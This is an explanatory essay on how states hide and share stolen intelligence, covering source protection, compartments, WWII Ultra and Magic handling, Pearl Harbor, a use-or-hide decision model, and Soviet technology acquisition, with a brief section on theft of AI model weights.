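# Who Controls Stolen Intelligence Assets: Source Protection, Rival Services and Stolen AI Models

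## Why services hide what they steal, and why others want it

Intelligence services steal other states' secrets by recruiting informants, intercepting communications and breaking into computer networks. Sometimes they obtain a weapon design, an industrial process or a set of codes. The service that steals such a secret is rarely the body that can make the most use of it. An arms factory, for example, can do more with a weapon design than a spy agency can. So when a service copies a rival's most valuable secret, its own state has to decide who gets to use it.

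The holder of a stolen asset is the organisation that has it and decides on its use, whether or not it carried out the theft. Large states usually have several candidates. One is the state security service, a civilian body for intelligence and internal security, such as the Soviet KGB or China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). Another is military intelligence, which belongs to the armed forces, like the GRU in Moscow or the intelligence and cyber units of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Ministries, laboratories, state industries and contractors (private companies that hack or process stolen data for state bodies) can also be holders. Which organisation becomes the holder depends largely on the thief's need to hide the theft and on the rivalry among the bodies that want the asset.

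### A stolen radar, from theft to factory

In a hypothetical case, Norland's state security service recruits an engineer at a radar laboratory in Sutland. Over a year, the engineer photographs the complete design of a new airborne radar. Norland's aircraft factory has tried and failed to build a similar radar, and the design would save it years of work.

The engineer is the *source*, meaning the person, intrusion or technical access through which a service obtains secret material. In the United States, the National Security Act of 1947 made the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the CIA, responsible for protecting "sources and methods". Neither the act nor later presidential orders define the phrase, according to *Rethinking Classification*, part of the 1997 report of the Moynihan Commission, which Congress set up to review government secrecy. Agencies had stretched the phrase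 to cover even books and public broadcasts. The narrow meaning is more useful here, so *source protection* means limiting how the drawings are used and shared so that Sutland does not find the engineer.

One such limit is the *compartment*, a closed circle of named people allowed to know of a source or its material. It rests on the principle of *need to know*. The Moynihan Commission explained that a person must need the information to do their job, as well as hold a clearance. In Norland, a dozen officers know that the engineer exists, and a few more have seen the drawings. The factory's chief designer has the highest clearance in the country but does not know about the engineer or the drawings.

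*A Critique of the Codeword Compartment in the CIA*, an internal CIA study from 1977, describes how such circles work in practice. Each American agency could set up compartments on its own authority, and the originating department remained "the final arbiter" of access. Its rules favored the people who collected the material over those who had to use it. By one estimate, the CIA's electronics analysts needed ten times as many places in one compartment as the Navy gave the agency. Managers responded by rotating people in and out of the compartment, which undermined the purpose of restricting access. Still, 73 percent of the 163 employees who answered the study's questionnaire said they had not been denied compartmented information. The complaints emerged in detailed interviews and were mostly about particular systems.

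To get the drawings to the factory, Norland's service must either let more people in on the secret or change the material. *Sanitisation* means rewriting or disguising material so that its recipient, or anyone who sees it used, cannot tell where it came from. According to the CIA study, this requires another, less sensitive source that could plausibly have yielded the same information. Norland's officers might redraw the plans in the style of a domestic research institute and mix in details from Sutland's engineering journals.

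Sanitising a report removes some of its content, a quarter to a third by one estimate that the CIA cited. A written report is often still useful after that loss. American agencies have a standard format for sanitised text, the "tearline", which ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (2012) defines as a portion of a report that gives the substance without the source. (ODNI is the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American services.) A recipient may propose wording for a tearline, but the originating agency must approve it.

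But if a service cuts a third out of a radar design and the missing pages include the tolerances of one component, the factory cannot build the set, and its engineers will start asking questions that only someone in Sutland's laboratory could answer. The CIA's analysts had a milder form of this problem with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. They wanted the full text of intercepted messages, but the NSA sometimes preferred to send summaries.

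*Originator control* is the rule that the service which obtained material decides who else may have it. The American version is a marking called ORCON, and ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* sets out its rules. A recipient may share the material within its own organisation but needs the originator's advance permission to pass it further or to take any investigative, operational or legal action based on it. A recipient can therefore have a copy of a stolen asset without being free to use it. The originator should normally answer a request within three days, or within 24 hours if it is urgent, and must justify a refusal in writing. The refused agency can appeal to the Director of National Intelligence.

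The ORCON marking restricts circulation a good deal. When the NSA tried to avoid it on counterterrorism reports, dissemination rose by 75 percent, according to *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2006), an item in the agency's internal newsletter, SIDtoday.

If Norland's service eventually agrees, it makes a *handoff*, the transfer of stolen material from the service that took it to another body that will use it. Three engineers at the factory sign secrecy agreements and receive redrawn plans with a false account of their origin. The service keeps the right to approve each use. The engineers may never learn that the plans were stolen.

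### What discovery would destroy

Suppose Sutland finds out. It arrests the engineer, and Norland has lost its source.

Norland can also lose continuing access, which is the flow of future material such as test results, corrections to the drawings and details of the next radar. This can happen while the engineer stays free and unsuspected, if the laboratory bans cameras or moves the engineer to another project. Norland can also lose surprise without losing the engineer or the access. Once Sutland suspects that Norland knows the radar, it can change the frequencies or plan on the assumption that Norland's pilots can jam it, even if it never works out how Norland got the design.

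The copy usually survives all of this. The drawings are still in Norland's safe, and the factory can keep building from them after the engineer has gone to prison. A broken code is different, because it loses most of its value for reading future messages once the victim replaces it. ODNI allows the ORCON marking where material would expose sources or methods to countermeasures that would "nullify or measurably reduce" their effectiveness, and where disclosure could prompt a foreign government to start counterintelligence work. Both criteria concern future collection. A service that hopes for nothing more from a source has much less reason to hide what it already has.

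Norland therefore faces a *use-or-hide decision*, in which it weighs the gain from using the material now against the risk of losing the source by doing so. Allied codebreakers in the Second World War faced this decision repeatedly, and it can be described with simple mathematics.

Hiding intelligence can have worse consequences than a delayed aircraft. In June 1941, American Army and Navy intelligence agreed on only nine recipients for decrypted foreign communications. The commanders in Hawaii did not regularly receive the Japanese messages, and the CIA study attributes the disaster at Pearl Harbor in considerable part to mishandling of this compartmented material.

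### Why the services compete

Fear of discovery explains caution, but it does not fully explain why a service would keep a secret from colleagues who could be trusted with it, or why those colleagues fight so hard to get it.

Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that officials keep their knowledge secret because exclusive knowledge makes them superior to anyone who might criticise them. In the passage, which Harper's translated in *Weber* (2009), he wrote that bureaucracy invented the "official secret" and that officials defended it fanatically, well beyond the fields where their work required it. Weber was thinking of parliaments, which officials can keep weak by keeping them ignorant. He does not mention rival offices in the passage, but his argument easily extends to them.

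The Moynihan Commission opened its hearings with Weber. In his *Chairman's Foreword*, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described bureaucracies as "inherently conflictual, competing for resources and position". *A Culture of Secrecy*, a chapter in the Commission's historical appendix, goes further: "Secrets had become assets; organizations hoarded them", and parted with them sparingly, for something in return. The chapter labels this as conjecture. A year later, Moynihan dropped that qualification in his book *Secrecy*, writing that government had become "a kind of market" in which agencies traded one secret for another. The Association of Former Intelligence Officers, AFIO (1999), quoted the passage in its newsletter.

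The Commission's example is Operation SOLO, in which the FBI won over Morris Childs, a senior American Communist, in the early 1950s. Childs rose to deputy head of the party, travelled regularly to Moscow and Peking, and reportedly supplied a great deal of information about Kremlin politics and the growing tension between the Soviet Union and China. The FBI kept his role entirely to itself until word of it reached President Ford in 1974. This secrecy looks like hoarding, but also like ordinary prudence, since Childs could have been killed if he had been exposed during one of those trips. Outsiders can't tell the two motives apart from the FBI's behaviour, and the officials concerned may not have been able to either.

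Services also compete for the more everyday rewards of money and standing. In *Beyond Spy vs. Spy*, Peter Mattis (2012) urged analysts to study China's intelligence services as bureaucracies, including military intelligence's role in any competition for shares of the state budget and influence with the central leadership. A spectacular theft helps with both. If Norland's service gives the radar drawings directly to the leader, it gets the credit. If it passes them quietly to the factory, the minister for aircraft production may get the credit when the aircraft first flies.

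A service can have good reason to distrust another service's security. From 1946 the US Army was decrypting cables that Soviet intelligence officers had sent home, a project later called VENONA. The Army and the FBI did not tell the CIA until 1952. The cables indicated that Soviet agents had thoroughly penetrated the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime service that many regarded as the CIA's predecessor. The Commission's appendix, *Secrecy: A Brief Account of the American Experience*, treats the caution toward the CIA as appropriate. The apparent failure to tell President Truman is much harder to defend, although the historians Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner allow that he may have heard of the project and missed its importance. Moscow had learned of VENONA early on from a spy inside the Army's codebreaking agency, and for years it knew more about the project than the CIA did.

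No one had the power to settle disputes over compartments. The 1977 CIA study concluded that only a central arbiter could resolve them. Some twenty years later, according to Moynihan, John Deutch was preparing to step down as the CIA's director when he told senators that the director "has very little power" over what the dozen or so other agencies do.

Some rulers prefer to have rival intelligence services, because services that watch one another will find it hard to combine against the ruler. In 1999 James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, listed the safeguards that dictators use against coups, including maintaining several secret police, security and espionage services at once. The Dish's *Coup-Proofing* (2011) summarizes his list. Such a ruler has reason not to leave a decisive stolen asset with any single service, and might order a second copy for a rival service even at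 some risk to the source.

Dividing the services makes them worse at watching the population at large, though in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable the reviewer Brooks doubted that dictators' options are so limited and binary. Competition may also push services to prove their worth through repression. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, found that secret police are associated with more physical repression, particularly where several rival security organisations exist. That is a correlation across countries, and it concerns violence rather than espionage. But self-preservation is among the mechanisms they propose, and a service that fears for its survival would have the same reason to keep hold of a stolen asset.

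### The case for having rivals

Rivalry can be useful because a leader with two services that report separately can catch one of them in an error or a self-serving story. Mattis raised this point about China in 2012, arguing that if military intelligence turned inward to serve the army's own needs, Beijing might "lose an alternative" to civilian services preoccupied with internal security. China has since reorganised its military intelligence, but the argument does not depend on how it was organised then. In the invented case, Norland's state security service has a strong interest in believing that its engineer is genuine. If Sutland has caught the engineer and is sending doctored drawings, a military intelligence officer with a separate informant in the same laboratory may be the only person in Norland able to notice.

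That works only if somebody compares the two sets of drawings, which compartments make difficult, and if leaders will listen. Moynihan recalled that in spring 1960 the social scientist Lloyd Free polled a thousand Cubans and found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. American agencies received the results, but the United States went ahead with the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961, expecting a popular revolt that never came. Moynihan suspected that the poll would have had more influence if it had been classified.

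### Model weights and the five questions

Model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes an AI model work, are a new kind of target. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. A state might steal the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, to gain abilities its own companies lack without repeating the research and training, or to search a rival's system for weaknesses. As with the radar drawings, the stolen copy remains after the theft is discovered, but using the weights would reveal different things than using the drawings would.

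The same five questions apply to a stolen code, a microchip or a model. For Norland's radar the answers are short:

1. **Who first held the stolen material?** The state security service that recruited the engineer.
2. **How did the holder disguise its origin?** Officers redrew the plans and credited them to a domestic institute.
3. **Who else wanted it?** The aircraft factory and its ministry, and military intelligence, which would have liked the credit.
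4. **Who ended up using it?** The factory, with the service approving each use.
5. **What did the secrecy cost?** Months of delay, up to a third of the content, and a team of engineers who could not ask anyone about the missing pages.

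## British and American codebreaking in the Second World War

During the Second World War, British and American codebreakers read much of the enemy's most secret radio traffic. *Ultra* was the name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, especially those of Germany's Enigma machine. *Magic* was the American name for decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages. The codebreakers could lose either source as soon as the enemy changed ciphers.

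Both governments kept this material in compartments. The British eventually added a channel that carried Ultra to generals in the field, with rules on how they could use it. In 1941 the United States had nothing comparable for Magic.

### How Ultra reached a commander

The Enigma machine scrambled each letter of a message through a set of rotating wheels. Before the war, French intelligence obtained an agent's report with the results of a test on the machine. British analysts studied the report but missed its significance, apparently because of one person's mistake. Polish analysts used the same report to reconstruct the wiring of the wheels, and devised a way to run quickly through the possible settings. The French then passed the Polish results to London. Brigadier John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, gave this account for the NSA's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination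 of COMINT*, a postwar review of who had received communications intelligence and how it was disguised.

The British codebreakers belonged to the Government Code and Cypher School at Bletchley Park, north-west of London. Hut 6 worked on the German Army and Air Force versions of Enigma, and Hut 3 corrected the decrypted texts and sent them out. In March 1944 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, wrote to General Dwight Eisenhower setting out how American commands in Europe would receive this intelligence. An Army study in the NSA's records, based mainly on reports by the officers who did the work, describes the routine they followed.

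Hut 3 decided which commands needed an item of intelligence and wrote a factual signal, leaving estimates of German intentions to others. Clerks enciphered it on a Typex machine or with a one-time pad, a random key that sender and receiver use once and destroy. At the receiving headquarters, a radio unit received the signal and a Special Liaison Unit (SLU) deciphered it. Most SLU personnel were British. The SLUs answered to a parent unit at Eisenhower's headquarters, and the general they served did not control them.

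At an American command, the SLU handed the message to an "Ultra representative", an intelligence officer specially trained at Bletchley. About 28 officers held this job in Europe at one time or another. Only two were regular soldiers, and the largest group had been lawyers. The SLU usually delivered messages four times a day, but brought the most urgent ones at once. The representative signed for each message, worked in a guarded tent or van, and briefed the authorised readers for 15 to 30 minutes each morning. Afterwards, the representative destroyed the message or returned it to the SLU to be destroyed.

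At an army headquarters, the standard readers of Ultra were the commander, the chief of staff and the heads of intelligence and operations. A British–American agreement of June 1943, which the U.S. Department of Defense (1943) has released, had already confined the material to people who required it for their duties. Each reader signed a form acknowledging the penalties for disclosure, which applied during and after the war. Ultra did not normally go to a corps, the next formation below an army, unless the corps was operating independently. A commander who wanted to add a reader had to apply through the SLU to London or Washington. The lists still grew, and the NSA review found extra staff officers reading Ultra in at least two American headquarters.

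The regulations were particularly strict about paper. No headquarters below an army group could keep an original message, and its notes could give no clue to the source. Readers could not take Ultra papers out of the building or send a message on to another headquarters, even an authorised one. They had to ask Bletchley or the SLU to forward it. This was originator control, decades before the ORCON marking. A summary that drew on Ultra fell under the same restrictions as the original. The location of a German division could go into ordinary secret papers only after enough time had passed for the Germans to suppose the Allies had learned it another way.

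In practice the representatives wrote down a great deal. One kept a card for every German airfield, and another kept records on every unit of division size or larger on the Western Front. They used no more than 5 to 10 percent of these entries, according to the Army study, but they could not tell in advance which ones they would need.

The channel was also slowest for the headquarters nearest the fighting. Armies had to use one-time pads, while some larger headquarters had machines that let the same staff handle at least three times as many messages. The rule against machines at army headquarters dated from North Africa, where German forces might have overrun a headquarters and captured one. The rule stayed in force in France, although that danger had largely gone. One Special Liaison Unit (SLU) officer complained that forward stations often held up important items while waiting for corrections.

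### How commanders disguised what they knew

Commanders could not attack a specific target revealed by Ultra until a suitable reconnaissance had taken place. If a decrypt gave the route of a supply convoy, for example, the commander would send an aircraft to fly over the convoy, close enough for the sailors to notice. When bombers arrived some hours later, the survivors would report that a reconnaissance aircraft had found them. The aircrew did not need to know why they flew that route, because the regulations allowed pilots to be told only details that the Allies could have learned by other means.

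The Army study in the NSA records describes a case on land. Early one morning a signal reported a large concentration of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. To disguise the source, the air commander's staff ordered a reconnaissance flight that included the area. The pilot reported the vehicles, and fighter-bombers already nearby turned to attack, so the disguise caused very little delay. By evening the airmen claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles.

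In March 1945 a decrypt revealed that two factories were making all the medium howitzer ammunition for the German armies in the west. The Allies had known of the factories but not of their importance. The US Ninth Air Force destroyed both within hours and bombed at least two similar sites nearby to make the choice of targets look less well informed. Commanders did not always need such cover. When Allied aircraft were attacking villages behind the front every day, a staff that learned of a German division assembling in one of them could add that village to the next list of targets.

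Early in the war the British disguised all their high-grade decrypts as reports from spies, and Churchill's circle called the supposed agent "Boniface". Tiltman recalled three kinds of reader. Some knew the truth and used the reports properly. Others guessed it and were a danger because they were not bound by the rules. The rest believed the cover story and threw the reports away as the "worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels". The British had dropped the disguise by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons rather than because anyone had seen through it.

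A better disguise was to attribute the intelligence to a source that readers already trusted. The US Navy gave its Atlantic commanders the positions of German submarines as estimates supposedly from radio direction-finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signals. According to the NSA review, the Germans concluded that the Allies had invented or greatly improved some long-range detection device. Many in the US Navy also credited the direction-finders. The 1943 agreement in the U.S. Department of Defense files required users to hide the origin of even lower-grade decrypts in any action or document.

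Disguising the source could also make true information hard to believe. The First French Army fought under the American-led Sixth Army Group, whose officers could not let the French suspect that Ultra existed. On the few occasions when they urgently needed to pass on Ultra intelligence, they concocted "an approximately correct story" from agents' reports and air reconnaissance. For about six months the French protested indignantly at American estimates that the German forces facing them were about a quarter of the First French Army's strength. The French thought the German forces were four times as large as their own, and the Americans could not explain how they knew otherwise.

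The NSA's reviewers, who guarded such secrets themselves, judged that the late-war rules were sound, protected the source and allowed the fullest use of it. The representatives in the field were less comfortable, reporting that a commander responsible for winning a battle found the temptation to misuse Ultra "well-nigh irresistible at times" and that daily reminders did not fully remove it. One of them put up a poster that reduced the regulations to five simple rules.

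### Coventry

The best-known story about protecting Ultra is that Churchill let the German air force destroy Coventry. On the night of 14 November 1940, three hundred bombers attacked the city and killed 507 civilians. According to the story, Churchill had learned the target from Enigma but gave no warning because that would have revealed the source.

*Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence* (McIver, 2002) rebuts the claim in its title and traces the story to books by F. W. Winterbotham, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson. Winterbotham, a former RAF officer, started it in *The Ultra Secret*. The story was still circulating 85 years after the Coventry raid, when the historian Chris Smith addressed it in a podcast by Anglotopia (2025).

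Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, used the Air Ministry papers and the diaries of Churchill's staff. On 12 November, Enigma decrypts showed that a major raid, code-named Moonlight Sonata, was imminent, but did not identify its target. Air Intelligence offered five possibilities: central London, Greater London, the Thames Valley, the Kent coast and the Essex coast. A captured German pilot had named Coventry and Birmingham as targets for a raid between 15 and 20 November, but Bletchley's analysts doubted this because later information pointed to London.

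The summary that Churchill read on 14 November put the target "probably in the vicinity of London", with Coventry and Birmingham as alternatives. That afternoon he set off for the country, opened a box of secret intelligence in the car, and told the driver to turn round. He sent the typists at Downing Street home and two secretaries to a deep shelter, then spent the night on the Air Ministry roof waiting for a raid on London that did not come. His actions suggest that he did not know the bombers were going to Coventry.

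Officials learned that Coventry was the target only when they detected the radio beams guiding the German aircraft. The Air Ministry then sent eight bombers to attack the airfields in France, kept fighters over the city and ordered fire engines from the surrounding towns. A week earlier, Churchill had ordered stronger anti-aircraft defences for Coventry after a minister complained that it was poorly protected.

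Gilbert wrote for a journal devoted to Churchill, so readers may doubt his account, but he cites the files. They do contain a warning about Coventry, but it came from a prisoner, and acting on it would not have endangered Enigma. The International Churchill Society quotes John Colville, one of Churchill's private secretaries, who agreed that everyone concerned knew they must not arouse German suspicions for a passing advantage, but wrote that "no dilemma arose" over Coventry.

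### Magic and the calendar

American codebreakers had to manage a rivalry between the Army and the Navy as well as an intelligence source. In autumn 1940, the US Army's Signal Intelligence Service solved Purple, the machine that encrypted Japan's most important diplomatic messages, with a smaller contribution from the Navy's codebreaking section, OP-20-G. *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 1994) describes how the Washington Navy Yard built copies of the machine from the Army's wiring designs, after which both services worked on the daily keys. The Army and Navy each received a copy in Washington, and another went to the Philippines. The British in London got the equipment intended for Hawaii.

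The US Army and Navy had originally agreed that the Navy would process Japanese diplomatic traffic, but the Army General Staff ordered its own codebreakers to keep working on it. According to the NSA's *Army and Navy Get Their Act Together* (2021), they settled the matter by having the Army decrypt and translate the messages on even-numbered days and the Navy on odd-numbered days. They also took alternate months to deliver the results to the president and other senior readers, starting with the Army in January 1941. The NSA's historians say the odd–even arrangement was in place "by October 1941" and attribute it to the growing volume of messages, but the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1940* (2023) dates it to 3 October 1940.

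The volume of messages justified having two teams, but not dividing the work by date, because a running exchange between Tokyo and one of its embassies would pass back and forth between the services. The scheme did give each service an equal share of the work, and the alternating months gave each a turn supplying the President. The Army and Navy were competing for scarce money in the 1930s, and in 1933 Navy officers were wary of sharing secrets because they thought the Army had been "indiscreet" in talking to the State Department about diplomatic intercepts.

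Station HYPO (2025), a website on naval codebreaking, gives a more favourable account, in which the two organisations worked in "perfect coordination" during 1941. The NSA's historians concluded that each ran its codebreaking with little reference to the other. These judgements are more compatible than they seem, because the services coordinated closely on the one stream of messages that both had to deliver, and much less on anything else.

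The Army and Navy did agree on keeping other agencies out of codebreaking. The Federal Communications Commission and the Office of Censorship also had people breaking codes, and Marshall and Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, asked President Roosevelt to stop them for fear of leaks. Roosevelt gave the order on 8 July 1942, which also left the two services with fewer competitors. Their fear was reasonable, since they had found one possible breach in the State Department.

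In January 1941 the services agreed on ten readers for Magic. The NSA lists them:

- the president
- the secretaries of state, war and the navy
- the Army's chief of staff and the chief of naval operations
- the heads of the two services' war plans divisions
- the heads of their two intelligence organisations

The 1977 CIA study counted nine in June. Every morning at eleven, officers showed the latest messages to a small group of intelligence and communications chiefs. A naval officer then took the important ones to the president's naval aide, and an Army officer took them to the secretary of state. None of these readers could keep a copy, so a reader who remembered something odd from September could not look at it again in November.

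### What the commanders in Hawaii did not see

Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army forces that defended it. Neither was on the list of people who received decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages. On 24 September 1941 the Japanese Foreign Ministry asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the exact positions of ships in the harbour on a grid. American codebreakers read this instruction, later known as the "bomb plot message", and passed it to senior officers in Washington, who showed little interest in it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. No one sent it to Kimmel or Short. Japanese carrier aircraft attacked on 7 December and killed 2,403 Americans.

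The U.S. Congress' *Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946), the report of a joint inquiry issued that July, spread the blame among the commanders in Hawaii and the War and Navy Departments, and a minority of members also censured Roosevelt. In passages that the NSA review reproduces, the majority criticised officials for valuing the secret of the broken codes above the information in the messages. As a result, they wrote, many policymakers in Washington knew nothing of the most pertinent information about Japan. They thought a careful paraphrase could have protected the source, and pointed out that the government already trusted clerks, translators and technicians with the originals.

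According to a summary of the inquiry now held by the CIA (1946), the extremely limited distribution kept the Japanese unaware that anyone was reading their messages. The inquiry's complaint was about the harm this secrecy caused, and historians and officials still disagree about how great that harm was.

Kimmel's defenders argue that the missing messages would have shown him where to look. Kimmel told the Army's inquiry in 1944 that no intelligence he had gave reason to expect an air attack on Pearl Harbor. According to a statement quoted in the Star-Advertiser, later investigations documented that "necessary and critical intelligence" was withheld. Edwin Dorn, an under secretary of defense, partly agreed in his Pentagon review, *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995). He accepted that the bomb plot message and other Magic material might have given Kimmel and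 Short more urgency and led them to see Hawaii as a likely target.

Dorn nevertheless recommended against restoring Kimmel's and Short's rank, because the intelligence they did have justified more vigilance than they showed. On 27 November both received a warning of war, though it pointed to the Philippines and South-East Asia. An earlier estimate for Hawaii's joint defence plan had named air attack as the main danger to the islands, and the Army inquiry set this against their testimony (ibiblio, *Critical Period*). Kimmel learned on 2 December that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers. He did not tell Short, who kept his fighters on four hours' notice and much of his anti-aircraft ammunition away from the guns. Kimmel lacked the aircraft to search in every direction, but he could have used cruisers and destroyers to keep watch at sea.

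The strongest point against Kimmel's side is that officers in Washington read the bomb plot message and did not conclude that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor. But those officers had many other messages to consider, and Kimmel's fleet was in that harbour, so the message could reasonably have worried him more. Dorn thought that different choices in Hawaii might not have prevented the attack but could have made the disaster smaller. The message might have prompted some of those choices, though Kimmel's silence about the missing Japanese carriers is a reason not to be too sure.

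Secrecy also affected what happened to the two men afterwards. Kimmel asked for a court-martial to clear his name but did not get one. Dorn found no proof that officials were protecting themselves, and suggested that they may have lacked grounds for a conviction. But he noted that a trial would almost certainly have revealed Magic.

### A model of when to use a secret source

The decision to use or hide intelligence can be modelled mathematically. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod treated cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons as versions of one problem, in which a government can usually achieve surprise only by risking the means of achieving it. He asked when a government should take that risk and when it should wait for a more important event. He concluded that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting an opponent just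 when the stakes become large, because an opponent who follows the model behaves predictably on ordinary days and saves the surprise for an important one.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to computer intrusions. In each period, say a year, the owner of a source sees the current stakes, *s*, which measure how much it would gain by using the source now. It does not know future stakes, only how likely different values are. Four other quantities matter:

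- *P*, persistence, is the chance that the source survives to the next period if the owner does not use it.
- *S*, stealth, is the chance that it survives if the owner does use it.
- *w* is the weight that the owner puts on the next period. With *w* = 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90 percent of the same gain today.
- *V* is the value of holding the source, assuming that the owner uses it well.

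*P* is below 1 because a source can disappear for reasons unrelated to its use. For example, the Japanese switched their main embassies to Purple in 1939, and the Americans needed about eighteen months before they could read the embassies' messages again.

An owner who uses the source gains *s* now and has a chance *S* of still holding something worth *V* next period. The total is *s* + *wSV*. An owner who hides it gains nothing now but has the better chance *P* of keeping it, which is worth *wPV*. Using it is the better choice when

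*s* + *wSV* ≥ *wPV*, or in other words when *s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the threshold, *T*. It equals the extra risk of loss from using the source, multiplied by the discounted value of what the owner might lose. Axelrod and Iliev got the same answer by calculating *V* for each possible threshold and picking the threshold with the highest *V*.

*V* depends on *T*, and *T* depends on *V*, so the two have to be solved together. Suppose that the stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The owner can always get *wPV* by hiding the source, and does better than that only when the stakes exceed *T*. This happens with probability 1 − *T*, and the average improvement is then (1 − *T*)/2. So *V* = *wPV* + (1 − *T*)²/2, which rearranges to

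(1 − *wP*)*V* = (1 − *T*)²/2.

Let *w* and *P* both be 0.9, so that 1 − *wP* is 0.19. If *S* is also 0.9, using the source adds no risk. The threshold is zero, the owner uses the source every time, and *V* is 0.5/0.19, or about 2.63. If *S* is 0.3, then *T* = 0.9 × 0.6 × *V* = 0.54*V*. Putting that into the equation gives *V* ≈ 0.82 and *T* ≈ 0.44. The owner passes up 44 percent of its opportunities, and the source is worth less than a third of what it was when *S* was 0.9.

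| Chance of surviving use (*S*) | Use when stakes exceed (*T*) | Share of periods with use | Value of the source (*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 100% | 2.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 68% | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 56% | 0.82 |

A good disguise raises *S*. With stakes of 0.4, an owner whose *S* is 0.3 should keep quiet, but should attack if a reconnaissance flight can raise *S* to 0.6 every time. The reconnaissance rule, the decoy bombing and the false direction-finding reports both protected Ultra and let the Allies use it more often. The daily raids on villages had the same effect, though nobody planned it, because the Germans could learn nothing from one more raid.

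Disguise has drawbacks, such as the hours spent waiting for the aircraft to return. Axelrod and Iliev did not include these in their model, but they are easy to add. In the example, a single disguise that raises *S* from 0.3 to 0.6 is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.82, or about 0.22, on a scale where the largest possible stakes are 1. A commander should accept any delay that causes a smaller loss than that. On this view, the mistake over Magic in 1941 was to treat secrecy and exposure as the only options. A paraphrased warning to Hawaii would have carried some risk, but much less than forwarding the decrypts.

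The best threshold also depends on how the stakes are spread. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, with stakes set by the roll of a die and *S* at half of *P*, it rose from 1 for a source that would soon vanish to 4 for one that would last forever if unused. It rose further when they made the stakes more lopsided (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32). Stakes in war are very lopsided, which is an argument for more patience than the die example suggests. Owners are not always patient enough. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of China, which halted rare-earth exports in September 2010 while Japan was holding a Chinese trawler captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other countries then invested in new supplies, and China could not use the same threat as effectively again.

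The model assumes that the owner can estimate all these numbers, though Axelrod and Iliev thought the gains were the hardest to judge. It also assumes that the stakes in successive periods are unrelated, whereas a war can bring several critical weeks in a row.

A more serious omission for stolen secrets is that the model does not allow for several owners with different stakes. A general fighting a battle gains from using a decrypt today and may not care much about next year's decrypts, so the general's *w* is low and the threshold is close to zero. The codebreakers gain little from that battle and lose their whole source if the general is careless, so they want a threshold near the maximum. Both may be reasoning correctly given their own stakes. The Ultra system dealt with this conflict by keeping the liaison units outside the general's command and leaving decisions about further distribution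 to the codebreakers.

A second holder also gives the first less reason to wait. Suppose that *S* is 0.3 and that another organisation has the same source and uses it in half of all periods, whatever the first holder does. A source that the first holder leaves alone now survives with a probability of only 0.6, halfway between 0.9 and 0.3. The first holder's best threshold falls from 0.44 to about 0.19, because the other organisation's use will often destroy the source while the first holder is saving it. Axelrod and Iliev left the case of more than two holders to future research. Rival services such as the Soviet KGB and GRU would face this pressure whenever both depended on the same source.

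## The KGB, the GRU and the Soviet arms industry

Soviet technical espionage in the 1970s and 1980s started with requests from weapons designers. They asked for particular Western items, a government commission gave each request a priority and a price, and the intelligence services tried to get the items. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park, by contrast, collected whatever they could and then decided which generals might read it.

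The West learned how this system worked mainly from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who began giving its papers to France in 1981. The Office of the Secretary of Defense published many of the findings in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The paper did not mention Vetrov or name the agency that had prepared it, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told recipients in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), "you may find the graphics and style familiar".

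The Russians who wrote the original reports and the Americans who published them both had reasons to make the system look effective. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) warned that the KGB's officers wanted to impress their superiors. The Reagan administration wanted defence contractors and allied governments to guard their technology better, and sent them thousands of copies of the reports. The reports' description of how the system worked is probably more reliable than their claims about how much it achieved.

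### From a designer's request to a stolen part

The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, oversaw the development of all Soviet weapons. Its members included the ministers for aircraft, missiles, nuclear weapons, shipbuilding and electronics. The Office of the Secretary of Defense called it the most powerful organisation in Soviet defence production. The VPK also ran the national programme for acquiring Western technology.

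In the late 1970s, for example, Soviet designers were working on long-range cruise missiles, which needed a computer with a large memory to navigate. Soviet industry had trouble making such computers reliable. Three ministries jointly asked for Western components and programming devices for a cruise missile's memory. The VPK turned the request into a "requirement", an entry on a list of things to collect. It gave the entry its highest code, A-I, which was for items that might solve a problem in producing a future weapon, and let the collectors spend up to 170,000 rubles. A lower code, B-I, was for items that would save a lot of time and money.

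The VPK had about half a billion rubles a year for such purchases, worth roughly $1.4 billion in 1980. It allowed more than 50,000 rubles for documents on the control system of the American space shuttle, more than 200,000 for research papers on missile defence and more than 1.25 million for a torpedo. Some entries named the Western company that had the item, and even the person.

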